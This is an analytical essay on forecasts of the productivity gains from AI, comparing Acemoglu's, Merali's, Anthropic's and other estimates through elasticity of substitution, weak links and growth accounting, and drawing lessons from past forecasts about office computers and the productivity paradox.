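Baqaee and Farhi find this pattern across industries. In their simulations of the US economy, realistic dependence between industries makes bad shocks worse and good shocks less beneficial than Hulten's theorem implies. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output, and allowing for the rising cost share of oil raises the estimate to 0.61%. Over the long run, industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending. Baqaee and Farhi estimate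 that this reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to individual tasks, which they call weak links. Their model assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. The support for this comes mainly from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, including a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3 and more recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these capital–labour estimates, because those also reflect machines taking over new tasks.

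With an elasticity of 0.3 and Merali's other inputs, the national gain is 8.8%. Even if the exposed work became free, output would rise by only 18.8%, so no amount of model progress could produce a 20% gain from these tasks alone. This ceiling is 12.8% at an elasticity of zero and disappears only at an elasticity of 1 or above.

Computers offer further evidence. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power had become far cheaper and more abundant. With an elasticity of 2, falling prices should have kept pushing the share up. The late 1990s fit the argument less well, since the share rose while prices were also falling fast. Perhaps firms were still finding new uses for computers quickly enough to outweigh the price falls.

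The elasticity could be higher for some of the work in Merali's trial. Baqaee and Farhi note that products from firms within one industry usually replace each other easily, even though products from different industries do not. If AI makes one consultancy's reports much cheaper, that firm may take business from its rivals. Its growth would then be a poor measure of the national gain, because its reports would be replacing theirs. An elasticity of 2 for the whole economy would require clients to buy many more reports in total and give up something else, such as meetings, site visits or equipment.

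Weak links limit growth only while something remains slow to improve. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices almost instantly but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps. In the Jones and Tonetti simulations, annual growth reaches just 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but explodes around 2060 if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has.

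Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this framework but expects automation to happen sooner. It expects growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. A low elasticity would then matter much less, because the remaining bottlenecks would not be human labour. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links.

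These disputes mostly concern the decades after 2035. For a ten-year forecast that covers a fifth of tasks, with people still doing the rest, an elasticity between 0.3 and 1 has better support than one of 2. With Merali's year-five inputs, that range gives a national figure of 9% to 12%.

### Why Acemoglu's figure may be too low

The strongest objections to Acemoglu's calculation concern what it omits. He takes task gains from trials of AI systems from 2023 or earlier and applies them to the whole decade. Merali criticises him for treating AI capabilities as fixed. The trend in Merali's trial is uncertain, but zero progress over ten years is a strange assumption for a technology that was improving quickly when Acemoglu wrote.

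The list of exposed tasks is fixed too, an assumption Merali shares. History suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stopped growing in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. The estimate is rough because they used an AI research tool to judge which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

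A forecast of 20% could hold without high substitution if AI affected more tasks. If the exposed share doubled to 39.8%, with every task feasible and workers still 2.751 times as productive on those tasks, an elasticity of 0.5 would give a national gain of 21%. A forecaster who assumes this has to explain why AI would reach twice as many tasks within ten years and why firms would use it on all of them.

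Acemoglu also leaves out several ways AI could raise output besides cutting the cost of existing work. He does not count improvements to tasks that machines already do, such as managing stock or detecting fraud, because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks. He discusses new tasks, but mainly harmful ones like online manipulation, which may raise measured GDP while making people worse off. His headline figure includes no gain from useful new products.

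Faster research could matter more than any of these. Acemoglu thinks large scientific advances from AI are unlikely to affect output within ten years. Merali also leaves them out and suggests that 19.9% may therefore be a lower bound. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) review the evidence in *Bridging Distant Ideas* and find it mixed. In one study of papers from 1980 to 2025, natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%.

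Bazzichi and colleagues' own model suggests one reason more research might not mean bigger discoveries. AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps competitors, so a firm with a new product has less time to profit before someone replaces it. Past a certain level of automation, firms in the model switch to safer, smaller improvements. Total growth can still rise because the improvements come more often.

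Acemoglu's first draft put the ten-year gain at 0.71%. In response, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) argued that 0.71 percentage points was a plausible gain per year. That is ten times Acemoglu's estimate and close to what other economists have since calculated.

### How other forecasts compare

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu by changing some of his empirical choices. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or about 7% over ten years. If the cost saving is 14.4%, as in Acemoglu's calculation, AI would have to affect about half of the economy's work to produce a gain that large, compared with 4.6% in his calculation.

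The Goldman Sachs estimate of an extra 1.5 points a year is for labour productivity, so part of it comes from extra investment. A forecast by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, implies a ratio of TFP growth to labour productivity growth of about 0.6. At that ratio, the Goldman Sachs estimate equates to about 0.9 points of TFP growth a year, or 9% over a decade.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, starts from 100,000 conversations between Claude and its users. Claude estimated how long each task took with AI and would have taken without it. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%. Anthropic assumed that the whole US economy would adopt AI for these tasks within ten years and that the models would not improve. On those assumptions, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by an extra 1.1%.

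An 80% time saving is the same as a 400% productivity boost. Anthropic instead uses the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old time to the new, which gives 161%. Adding up these logarithms amounts to assuming an elasticity of 1. Anthropic's estimate of the TFP gain over ten years is about 11%, close to the 12.2% that Merali's inputs give at the same elasticity.

Claude's time estimates are less reliable than those from a trial. For 1,000 software tasks with known durations, the rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude also saw only the conversation, so Anthropic could not count the time people later spent checking and correcting the work.

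Acemoglu's and Anthropic's forecasts differ most in the gain per task, but they also differ in the share of work affected. *AI Economics* (2026) puts both forecasts into one formula and attributes the whole gap to the gain per task. If every affected task had the typical 80% saving, Anthropic's 1.8% a year would imply that affected tasks account for about 11% of US wages. Acemoglu's share is 4.6%, less than half of that, because he expects firms not to use AI for most of the tasks exposed to it.

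In January 2026 Anthropic added data on how often Claude succeeded. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that when businesses sent tasks to Claude through their own software, it succeeded on around 60% of those under an hour and about 45% of those over five hours. People who used the chat website did better on long tasks because they could correct Claude along the way. After allowing for failures and the extra work they cause, Anthropic lowered its forecast to between 1.0% and 1.2% a year, as iAfrica reports. This correction should shrink if later models fail less often.

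The table puts all the forecasts on the same scale by converting labour productivity to TFP at the 0.6 ratio, so the converted figures are approximate.

| Forecast | Published figure | TFP gain over ten years | Inputs that set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% TFP in total | 0.7% | AI affects 4.6% of tasks; gains from early trials; no model progress |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 1.0–1.2% a year, labour productivity | 6–7% | Deducts failed tasks |
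| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year, TFP | 7% | Acemoglu's method with different empirical choices |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year, labour productivity | 9% | Widespread adoption |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8% a year, labour productivity | 11% | 80% time saving; universal adoption; no model progress |
| Merali | About 20% in total | 20% | All exposed tasks feasible; five years of progress; boost in place of cost saving |

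Four of the six forecasts lie between 6% and 11%, but they do not independently confirm one another, because they use similar methods and two come from the same company. At the same ratio of 0.6, Merali's 20% would correspond to a rise of about 35% in labour productivity, or 3 points a year.

Incomplete adoption could lower all the larger figures. Anthropic says its calculation is not a prediction and does not account for how quickly firms actually adopt AI. If firms used AI for only half of the work it could feasibly do by the tenth year, an 11% gain would shrink to between 5% and 6%, even if every other input were right.

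## How forecasts from office-computer time savings turned out

Economists used time savings on office tasks to make national forecasts long before LLMs existed. In the early 1980s, the Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief and his colleague Faye Duchin collected estimates of how much labour word processors, robots and other computer-based machines would save, and entered them in a model of the whole US economy. According to Attewell (1994) in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, they predicted 11 million fewer jobs by 1990 and 20 million fewer by 2000.

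### How Leontief and Duchin made their forecast

The model used an input-output table, which lists what each industry has to buy from the others to produce a dollar's worth of goods. A carmaker buys steel, for example, and the steel mill buys coal. From a forecast of what final customers would buy, the model calculated how much each industry had to produce. Leontief and Duchin then multiplied each industry's output by the number of typists, managers, machinists and other workers it needed per unit.

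The model represents automation as a cut in those staffing needs. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986), a review for a US government commission, describes the cuts for office work. Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor would save 80% of typing time and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. (An 80% saving is a productivity gain of 400%, although Hunt and Hunt call it 500%.) Leontief and Duchin also assumed that 24% of secretaries typed full-time and that the rest spent a fifth of their time typing, so typing took up 39% of all secretaries' time.

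These inputs are multiplied together, much as Acemoglu multiplies exposed tasks, feasibility share and task gain. The saving by 1990 is 56% of working time for typists (1.00 × 0.70 × 0.80) and 22% for secretaries (0.39 × 0.70 × 0.80).

The 80% figure came from an unsigned 1978 article in a trade magazine, which put the increase in output at 500% to 1,000%. Other sources that Leontief and Duchin cited gave labour savings of up to 50%, and one research organisation had saved 20%. The table shows how much difference the choice of figure makes.

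| Typing time saved | Saving for typists by 1990 | Saving for secretaries by 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 22% |
| 50% | 35% | 14% |
| 20% | 14% | 5% |

Leontief and Duchin expected that when office computers saved time, managers would at first ask for more typing, but they thought a well-run office could stop this. They therefore assumed in their forecast that all the time saved would add to the firm's output or reduce its staff.

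The 11 million and 20 million are differences between a scenario in which technology stays as it was in 1980 and one in which firms adopt computers quickly. "Fewer jobs" meant fewer than the same output would have needed with 1980 technology. Both scenarios required more workers than the country was likely to have, so Leontief and Duchin made another version, reducing demand until the jobs matched the available workers. Even in that version, total employment rises by 34% between 1982 and 1995, to 144 million.

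In the forecast, the number of clerical workers falls from 18.0 million to 17.8 million over those 13 years, with 7% fewer secretaries, 18% fewer bank tellers and 72% fewer office-machine operators.

### What happened to jobs and output

Attewell wrote in 1994 that the predicted losses of clerical and administrative jobs had not occurred, and that administrative employment had instead grown steadily across a broad range of industries. This continued an older trend. Figures in the National Research Council's *Recent Trends in Clerical Employment* (1987) show that clerical workers rose from just under one in ten US workers in 1940 to one in five in 1980, a period that includes the first two decades of business computing.

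Total employment also rose, from 99.5 million people in 1982 to about 119 million in 1990 and about 137 million in 2000, according to BLS. This alone does not refute Leontief and Duchin, who also expected employment to grow. Nobody can observe how many people the United States would have employed in 2000 with 1980 technology.

The forecast also implies a surprisingly modest productivity gain. If about 150 million people were still in work in 2000 after a saving of 20 million workers, automation would have cut the labour needed by 20/170, or about 12%. Output per worker would be about 13% higher, which is roughly 0.6% a year over twenty years. Merali's forecast requires three times that annual growth, even though Leontief and Duchin assumed a larger saving on typing than Merali assumes for his exposed tasks, and also counted robots and machine tools. Their 80% saving on typing has only a small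 effect on national productivity because most people rarely type.

Output per hour grew 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, which could include a contribution of 0.6 points a year, so the forecast may have been more accurate about national productivity than about clerical jobs. The national totals aren't enough to tell, because many other things affected growth in those years.

Computers were the only source of productivity growth in Leontief and Duchin's model, which gave odd results for work that computers barely affected. They forecast 46% more farm workers by 1995, because demand for food would grow and the model didn't allow for better tractors or seeds. Hunt and Hunt point out that nobody expected this. They thought a forecast of what computers would change should start from a realistic picture of the economy without computers, including ordinary productivity growth in each industry.

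### Roessner's forecast for banks and insurers

In 1984 David Roessner and colleagues at Georgia Tech made a more detailed forecast of clerical work in banking and insurance. They split each job into six functions, such as entering data and communicating, and estimated how much time new technology would save on each. They expected optical scanning and voice recognition to be widely used by 1992, and software that could write software by 1998. Panels of eight experts from each industry reviewed this technology forecast.

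For the workload, Roessner extended past growth in a straight line. The table gives what he considered the most likely outcome.

| | Clerical staff in 1980 | Staff needed in 2000 without new technology | Labour saved by technology | Forecast staff in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 1,100,000 | 2,001,000 | 59% | 824,000 |
| Insurance | 924,000 | 1,324,000 | 57% | 568,000 |

The technology arrived later than the experts expected. Software that could take dictation at normal speaking speed reached ordinary buyers only in 1997, and programs that wrote their own code were not in general use by 2000.

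Hunt and Hunt also objected that Roessner's method gave nearly the same saving for every clerical job, from telephone operators to bank tellers. Between 1970 and 1978, however, telephone operators' share of bank employment fell by 60%, tellers' share rose by 15%, and computer operators' share more than doubled. Hunt and Hunt suspected that broad categories such as "input" hid the differences between jobs.

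They also objected that Roessner assumed productivity would more than double but didn't allow for prices to fall. If a bank can handle a payment for much less, it may charge less, and customers may make more payments. A fairly small response to lower prices would have overturned the forecast of job losses. Even with 59% less labour per transaction, banks would have needed all 1.1 million clerks if the workload in 2000 had been a third higher than Roessner assumed.

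### Heavy investment in finance without a take-off

Finance was a good place to look for gains from office computers because more than half of its workers were clerical and it had adopted office automation earlier than other industries. After 1967, real investment per employee in finance and insurance grew about five times as much as the private nonfarm average.

Hunt and Hunt found no matching rise in productivity up to 1983. Output per hour in banking and insurance tended to lag behind the private nonfarm average. In credit agencies and securities firms, it was slightly lower in 1983 than in 1958. Insurance productivity fell after 1977. Banking productivity declined for two years before improving after 1981.

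The data are poor because official investment figures did not separate computers from other equipment, and statisticians find it hard to define a bank's output. One result suggests that computers saved some clerical labour. Clerical workers' share of jobs in finance fell between 1972 and 1982, which on its own would have removed about 138,000 jobs, or 7% of the industry's 1972 clerical workforce. But finance employed 37% more clerical workers in 1982 than in 1972 because the industry and the whole economy had grown.

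Costs may explain part of the missing gain. The market research firm IDC estimated that the labour saved by an office automation project over five years was usually worth no more than half the cost of installing it, even before counting training costs. Offices also adopted the equipment more slowly than the publicity suggested. In a 1983 survey of 1,264 secretaries at larger workplaces, fewer than half had a word processor, memory typewriter or personal computer anywhere in their part of the office, and fewer than a quarter had one at their own desk.

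### Mistakes about jobs and mistakes about productivity

A forecast of job losses can be wrong even if its estimate of productivity is right. Suppose a bank has 100 clerks and new computers halve the time they need for each payment. If customers then make twice as many payments, the bank keeps all 100 clerks and its output per clerk doubles. The bank also keeps them all if the number of payments stays the same and the clerks spend the time saved on longer internal reports, but then its output per clerk doesn't change.

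Employment is the same in both cases, so the survival of clerical jobs is weak evidence about whether computers raised productivity. It does show that Roessner, Leontief and Duchin were wrong about staffing. The table separates the effects of their main assumptions.

| Assumption | Effect on the jobs forecast | Effect on the productivity forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Word processors save 80% of typing time (Leontief and Duchin) | Too few clerical jobs | Too high |
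| Voice input and AI spread in the 1990s (Roessner) | Too few clerical jobs | Too high |
| Cheaper services attract no extra demand (both forecasts) | Too few clerical jobs | Little or none |
| Easier editing creates no lasting extra work (Leontief and Duchin) | Too few clerical jobs | Too high, unless the extra work has value |
| Only computers raise productivity (Leontief and Duchin) | Too many jobs outside offices | Too low |

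The assumption about extra work deserves the most attention in a productivity forecast today, because it determines whether a faster worker adds anything to the forecast of national output.

### Where the saved time went

Attewell surveyed 187 firms in the New York area about their computer applications, such as systems for paying bills, taking orders or assessing loan risks. Managers gave full figures on staff and workload for 489 of these applications, and reported that output per worker was on average 78% higher than with the previous technology. This is close to the 81% rise in pay per minute in Merali's trial.

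With the same amount of work to do, the firms would have needed 44% less labour for these tasks (1 − 1/1.78). But managers reported that the volume of work had risen by 76%, so on these averages the firms needed only about 1% less labour (1.76/1.78 = 0.99). Across the whole survey, 19% of applications led to fewer jobs on the task, 20% led to more and 61% made no difference. Job gains exceeded job losses by 1.3% of the firms' total employment.

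If the extra work was worth what it cost, the survey also gives a rough check on the elasticity of substitution. When a task becomes 78% more productive, its volume grows by about 78% if the elasticity is 1 and more than triples (1.78² = 3.17) if it is 2. The reported growth of 76% is much closer to the result for an elasticity of 1, and using that value lowers Merali's national gain from 19.9% to 12.2%. The true elasticity may be lower still, since firms whose orders are growing have more reason to buy an ordering system, and some of the extra volume would have come anyway.

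Attewell's review also describes the extra work. Stuart Card and colleagues at Xerox found that people writing on a word processor made nearly five times as many changes as people writing by hand. Some were corrections or adjustments to fonts and margins, but most of the difference came from reworking the text. Independent experts judged that fewer than half of these refinements made the text easier to understand, and the finished documents were no better than the handwritten ones.

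Brian Pentland found a similar pattern among more than a thousand tax auditors at the Internal Revenue Service who used laptops. Auditors who used the software more said they did better work, but not that they worked faster. The case files did not support the claim of better work. No feature of the software was associated with faster work, and several were associated with slower work. Pentland also found no evidence that word-processed reports made taxpayers more likely to accept an unfavourable result, although many auditors believed they did.

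In Pentland's comparison, auditors used word processing more in large and disputed cases, which probably take longer with or without a laptop. This could explain some of the slower work, but not why none of the features was associated with faster work.

Managers also misjudged how much computers helped them. In several experiments, managers and business students planned production either with a spreadsheet that let them test different options or without one. The spreadsheet users did not make better decisions, and in some experiments made worse ones, yet they believed their decisions had improved. Programmers in METR's first trial similarly overestimated their speed with AI.

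Some of the saving may have disappeared because people typed messages instead of talking. Speaking can be five times as fast as writing or typing, so a manager may spend longer typing a message, even on a computer, than having a short conversation, and the recipient then has to read it. The explanation is plausible, but Attewell had no data on how often people did this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

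New software also took time to learn. The firms in Attewell's survey had used their current applications for an average of three to four years. A typist might learn a Wang word processor, then WordStar on a personal computer, then WordPerfect, and lose much of the earlier knowledge each time. An experiment that measures people after they have learned a tool leaves out this learning time, which recurs whenever the employer changes the tool.

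### More managers and more administration

Much of the money spent on office computers went on producing information for managers, although computers were supposed to shrink administration. Paul Strassmann, a former Xerox executive, estimated that 64% of spending on information technology served management and the rest served operations. A study of 33 businesses in valve manufacturing found better performance only where firms had spent on systems for routine transactions, such as order entry and paying bills. Those systems received 22% of the firms' investment in information technology.

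The number of managers in the United States rose from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988, though the size of the increase is uncertain because the official definitions of occupations changed during that period. Attewell thinks a significant part of the recent growth reflected the work of running information systems and using their output. For example, he says a request for a new machine once needed a simple memo, but by the early 1990s it often needed a spreadsheet and several charts.

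Managers also took on work that their support staff used to do. Peter Sassone, an economist at Georgia Tech, reported this in a 1992 study of offices in large US companies. Many of the companies had bought computers and cut support staff, and highly paid managers and professionals were spending part of their day on typing, filing and copying.

When managers use computers to do work that secretaries used to do, a company can become less efficient even if output per hour rises. Suppose a secretary who costs $20 an hour takes two hours to produce a report, and a manager who costs $60 an hour can produce it on a computer in one hour. The report now takes half as many hours but costs $60 instead of $40. An experiment that measured how much time computers save managers would still count this as a success.

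Office computers also created work for other organisations. In the early 1970s, hospitals and doctors began to print bills by computer, and insurers received far more duplicates. Clerks checking claims by hand could not keep up, so the insurers needed computers to avoid paying the same bill twice. This extra work offset part of the time saved in billing offices.

A company could also benefit from computers without becoming more efficient. American Hospital Supply put ordering terminals in its customers' purchasing departments. Its sales rose from $915 million in 1974 to $3.4 billion in 1984, while its operating expenses stayed at 25% of sales. Much of its benefit came from winning a larger share of the market, which adds nothing to national productivity if rivals lose the same sales.

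### When an individual's gain reaches the organisation

Goodman, Lerch and Mukhopadhyay (1994), in *Individual and Organizational Productivity*, set out eight propositions about when faster individual work makes a whole organisation more productive. They expect the connection to be strongest where people work independently, as in separate departments of a shop, and weaker where work passes from person to person. Three of the obstacles they describe, each illustrated with the US Postal Service, matter especially for forecasts.

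One obstacle is slack, or unused time and equipment. If software halves the time a postal supervisor spends assigning staff, and the supervisor does nothing useful with the time saved, the post office handles no more mail and pays the same wages.

The gain may also fall on a peripheral task, one that could stop for a while without stopping production. Filling in records is peripheral, but choosing the program for a sorting machine is not, because it directly affects how much mail gets through. This applies mainly to output. An hour saved on paperwork is worth as much as any other hour saved if the supervisor then spends it on sorting, or if the post office can pay for one less hour of work.

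Third, bottlenecks can limit the gains from saving time. Sorting letters faster does not get more of them delivered if the trucks are already full. Rules can have the same effect. If a union agreement fixes the number of people in both the automated and the manual sorting sections, moving letters to the machines gives the manual sorters less to do but does not reduce the wage bill.

An example shows how much depends on these conditions. An insurer has eight employees who each work eight hours a day, and every claim passes through three steps. Two people enter claims at two hours per claim, four assess them at four hours per claim, and two arrange payment at two hours per claim, so each step can handle eight claims a day. New software then halves the time needed to enter a claim.

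| What the insurer does with the saved time | Employees | Claims per day | Change in claims per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the entry staff wait for work | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Moves one person to another department | 7 | 8 | +14% |
| Retrains staff and spreads them across all three steps | 8 | 9.1 | +14% |
| Lets entry staff write longer files, which add half an hour to each assessment | 8 | 7.1 | −11% |

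A forecaster who scales up the task gain would predict a 14% rise in output per hour. Data entry accounts for a quarter of the labour, so halving the time it takes saves 12.5% of all hours, and 1/0.875 is 1.14. This calculation is correct if the insurer moves people to where they are useful, but not if everyone stays in the same job, because the assessors can still handle only eight claims a day. In the last row, the software makes the company slower even though it works exactly as it did in the experiment.

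Goodman and colleagues note that slack can also help, because employees can use the spare time to redesign how the work is done, and the company may gain more from that later. A measurement taken soon after the software arrives would miss that later gain.

Goodman and colleagues offered their propositions as ideas for research, illustrated with examples, and did not estimate how often each obstacle occurs or how large its effect is. Their chapter appeared in the National Research Council's *Organizational Linkages* (1994), which calls for studies that follow a gain from one worker to the whole organisation. The book's panel could not agree on whether anyone could add up individual gains. Some members hoped to find mathematical rules for doing so, while others preferred to study the organisation as a whole.

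### How far to trust this evidence

The 78% and 76% from Attewell's survey are managers' own reports, and managers had also been confident that spreadsheets helped them when they did not. The survey covers one region and does not show how much of the extra volume the computers caused. If managers overestimated both figures by a similar amount, it would still be true that most of the saving went into extra work, but the estimated productivity gain would be wrong.

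Many of the studies of whole companies were small. One covered 40 insurers and another 60 manufacturing businesses. If a company spends 2% of its revenue on computers and gets back twice what it spends, the net benefit is only 2% of revenue, which is easy to miss among the other differences between 40 companies. Finding no gain in such a sample is weak evidence that there was none, and larger studies of firms in the 1990s did find gains.

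The period also matters, because most of the data come from the 1970s and 1980s, when many offices were using their first computers. Even then, some of the evidence was more favourable. Paul Osterman studied 40 industries between 1972 and 1978 and found that a 10% increase in computing went with a 1.8% fall in clerical employment, after allowing for changes in output and wages. That is a labour saving, but his data do not show whether it was worth the cost of the machines.

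Much of the extra work probably had value, too. Engineers with design software produced more drawings before settling on a design, and some of those designs may have been better. Employers asked health insurers for detailed breakdowns of their spending, and insurers that could not provide them lost customers. Bank customers used cash machines to withdraw smaller sums more often. Banks found it hard to charge for these withdrawals and did not employ fewer tellers, but customers no longer had to wait for the branch to open.

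Timothy Bresnahan tried to estimate such benefits from how much more computing financial firms bought as prices fell between 1958 and 1982. He concluded that mainframes were worth at least 1.5 to 2 times what the firms paid for them, counting the benefit to their customers. Attewell doubts the estimate because it assumes that buyers knew what the computers were worth to them. Many were buying in the hope of gains they could not measure.

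The value of the extra work probably differs from task to task. Experts who read the extra drafts in the Xerox experiment found no improvement, so those drafts had little value. The breakdowns that insurers produced had some value, because customers left when they could not get them. A forecaster will overestimate the gain from a faster tool by counting all additional work at full value, and underestimate it by counting only the reduction in staff.

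## How much computers contributed to slow and fast growth

Surveys of offices and firms cannot show how much computers added to the output of the whole country. Economists estimate this with growth accounting, which splits output growth into the contributions of labour, each kind of capital and TFP. With capital divided into computers and everything else, the formula is

output growth = (c × growth of computers) + (k × growth of other capital) + (l × growth of labour) + TFP growth

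where c, k and l are the shares of total income that computers, other capital and labour earn. If computers earn 1% of income and the stock of them grows by 30% a year, they add 0.3 percentage points to output growth. Subtracting the growth of hours worked from both sides gives a version for labour productivity, in which capital counts only if it grows faster than hours.

Nobody records how much income a firm's computers earn, so economists have to estimate it. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, assume that firms buy each kind of capital until all kinds earn the same net return, about 4% in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30% of its value that year through depreciation and another 34% because new ones were getting cheaper. To cover these losses and earn the 4% return, it had to bring in 68 cents that year for every dollar of its value. Multiplying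 this by the value of all such computers and dividing by total income gives their share of income.

Growth accounting assumes that computers were worth what firms paid for them. Some economists doubted this at the time. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) describes a study of US manufacturing by Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt in which an extra dollar of IT delivered only about 80 cents of value. If that was typical, the usual estimates of computers' contribution to growth are too high. Other economists found that computers earned more than ordinary equipment, which would make the estimates too low.

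### Computers' small share in the 1980s

The stock of computers grew very fast in the 1980s, from a very low level. *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) tried to explain why economists could find so little benefit from this growth. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) presents Oliner and Sichel's results side by side.

| Contribution to US output growth, points a year | 1970–79 | 1980–92 |
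|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All information-processing equipment | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Total output growth, % a year | 3.42 | 2.27 |

Computers accounted for about 0.9% of income in 1993, so even a 20% rise in the stock of computers would have added less than 0.2 points to growth. Adding software and the wages of people who worked with computers brings the contribution to 0.40 points for 1987–93. When Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers yielded unusually high returns, the contribution of hardware alone rose only from 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4.

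Brynjolfsson reached a similar conclusion with a rougher calculation. The stock of IT was worth about 10% of a year's national output. If it earned a return of 20%, it raised output by 2%. The country took about 30 years to build up that stock, so the average gain was less than 0.07% a year. A return between −20% and +40% would have changed annual growth by only about 0.1 points, which nobody could have distinguished from the effects of oil prices and recessions.

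Growth accounting gives a larger figure mainly because it counts the fall in computer prices. A firm that spends the same amount on computers every year gets far more computing power over time, so its real stock of computers keeps growing.

*The Productivity of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson 1991), an earlier draft, makes the same point using one office worker. The average white-collar worker had about $10,000 of IT, which at a 20% return would produce an extra $2,000 a year. That is 2% of the roughly $100,000 the worker cost in salary and overheads. A large time saving on one task could easily amount to no more than a 2% gain for the whole job.

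### What the small share leaves unexplained

The small share explains why computers did not lift national growth much before the 1990s, but not why growth had fallen. In the figures Triplett had in 1998, labour productivity grew 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1% afterwards, while TFP growth fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. To offset the fall in labour productivity growth, computers would have had to contribute nearly ten times as much as they did in the 1980s.

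Most of the slowdown was in TFP, and Oliner and Sichel say their method cannot explain it. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem". On this view, Solow's remark combined two separate puzzles. Computers' small share explains the easier one, why they added little to growth, but not why productivity growth slowed.

It also can't explain the weak results in studies of heavy IT users, where computers were a much larger part of the business. Stephen Roach, an economist at Morgan Stanley, found that output per production worker rose 16.9% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell 6.6%. Brynjolfsson objects that this comparison can mislead. If scheduling software lets a firm replace two truck drivers with one clerk, the firm becomes more productive, but its output per information worker falls. He does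 not think this objection resolves the problem, and he found few studies that showed a clear benefit.

Triplett suggests that people may also have expected too much because they noticed how many new things appeared, while productivity growth depends on how many appear relative to what already existed. The average grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. The later period added more products, but the total only roughly doubled, after roughly quadrupling in the earlier one. A constant rate of improvement requires more new products every year, so a long list of impressive inventions is poor evidence that growth has accelerated.

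### Where the growth of 1995–2004 came from

The same method shows a much larger contribution in the late 1990s. Oliner and Sichel estimate that computer hardware contributed 0.24 percentage points a year to output growth in 1991–95 and 0.62 points in 1996–99. Hardware's share of income rose only from 1.4% to 1.8%, but the stock of hardware grew by 36% a year in the later period, twice as fast as before. Firms were responding to computer prices, which fell by 15% a year in 1990–95 and nearly 28% a year in 1995–98, according to Jorgenson and Stiroh's *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000).

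Growth accounting separates two ways computers can raise national productivity. A bank that buys more computers gives its staff more equipment, which counts as capital deepening. A chip factory that makes a faster processor with the same labour and machinery raises its own total factor productivity (TFP), and therefore the country's.

Economists estimate the second effect largely from prices. If chip prices collapse while a factory's wages and material costs stay the same, the factory must be getting more efficient, or it would go out of business. Oliner and Sichel put TFP growth in semiconductors at 45% a year in 1996–99. Chips were only 0.9% of business output, but chip production still added about 0.4 points a year to national TFP growth (45% of 0.9%). That is as much as average annual TFP growth across all US businesses between 1974 and 1990.

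Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, later applied the method to the whole period.

| Contribution to growth in output per hour, points a year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| More of other capital per hour worked | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Changes in the workforce | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
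| TFP in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Adjustments for installation costs and spare capacity | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Total growth, % a year | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Growth rose by 1.5 percentage points after 1995. Using and making IT account for 0.73 points of this, or about half. TFP in the rest of business accounts for slightly more, 0.77 points, but growth accounting cannot identify the cause. Firms may have been reorganising around their computers, with help from training and other investment that the statistics missed. They may also have been responding to tougher competition, or working closer to full capacity in a boom.

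Earlier studies attributed more of the acceleration to IT. Oliner and Sichel put its share at about two-thirds for the period up to 1999. Jorgenson and Stiroh, who studied 1995–98, traced much of the rise in TFP growth to the industries that made IT and found little evidence that the rise had spread to the industries that used IT. The later figures include the years after the technology crash of 2000, when growth stayed high although IT contributed less.

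The estimates also depend on the method. Oliner and Sichel compare four studies of how much computer hardware contributed to growth in the late 1990s, with estimates ranging from −0.27 to +0.82 percentage points a year. Michael Kiley, whose estimate is the negative one, assumes that installing new computers disrupts a firm so much that the losses outweigh the gains until the investment boom ends. Oliner and Sichel think this exaggerates the disruption, since computers need maintenance and support long after installation.

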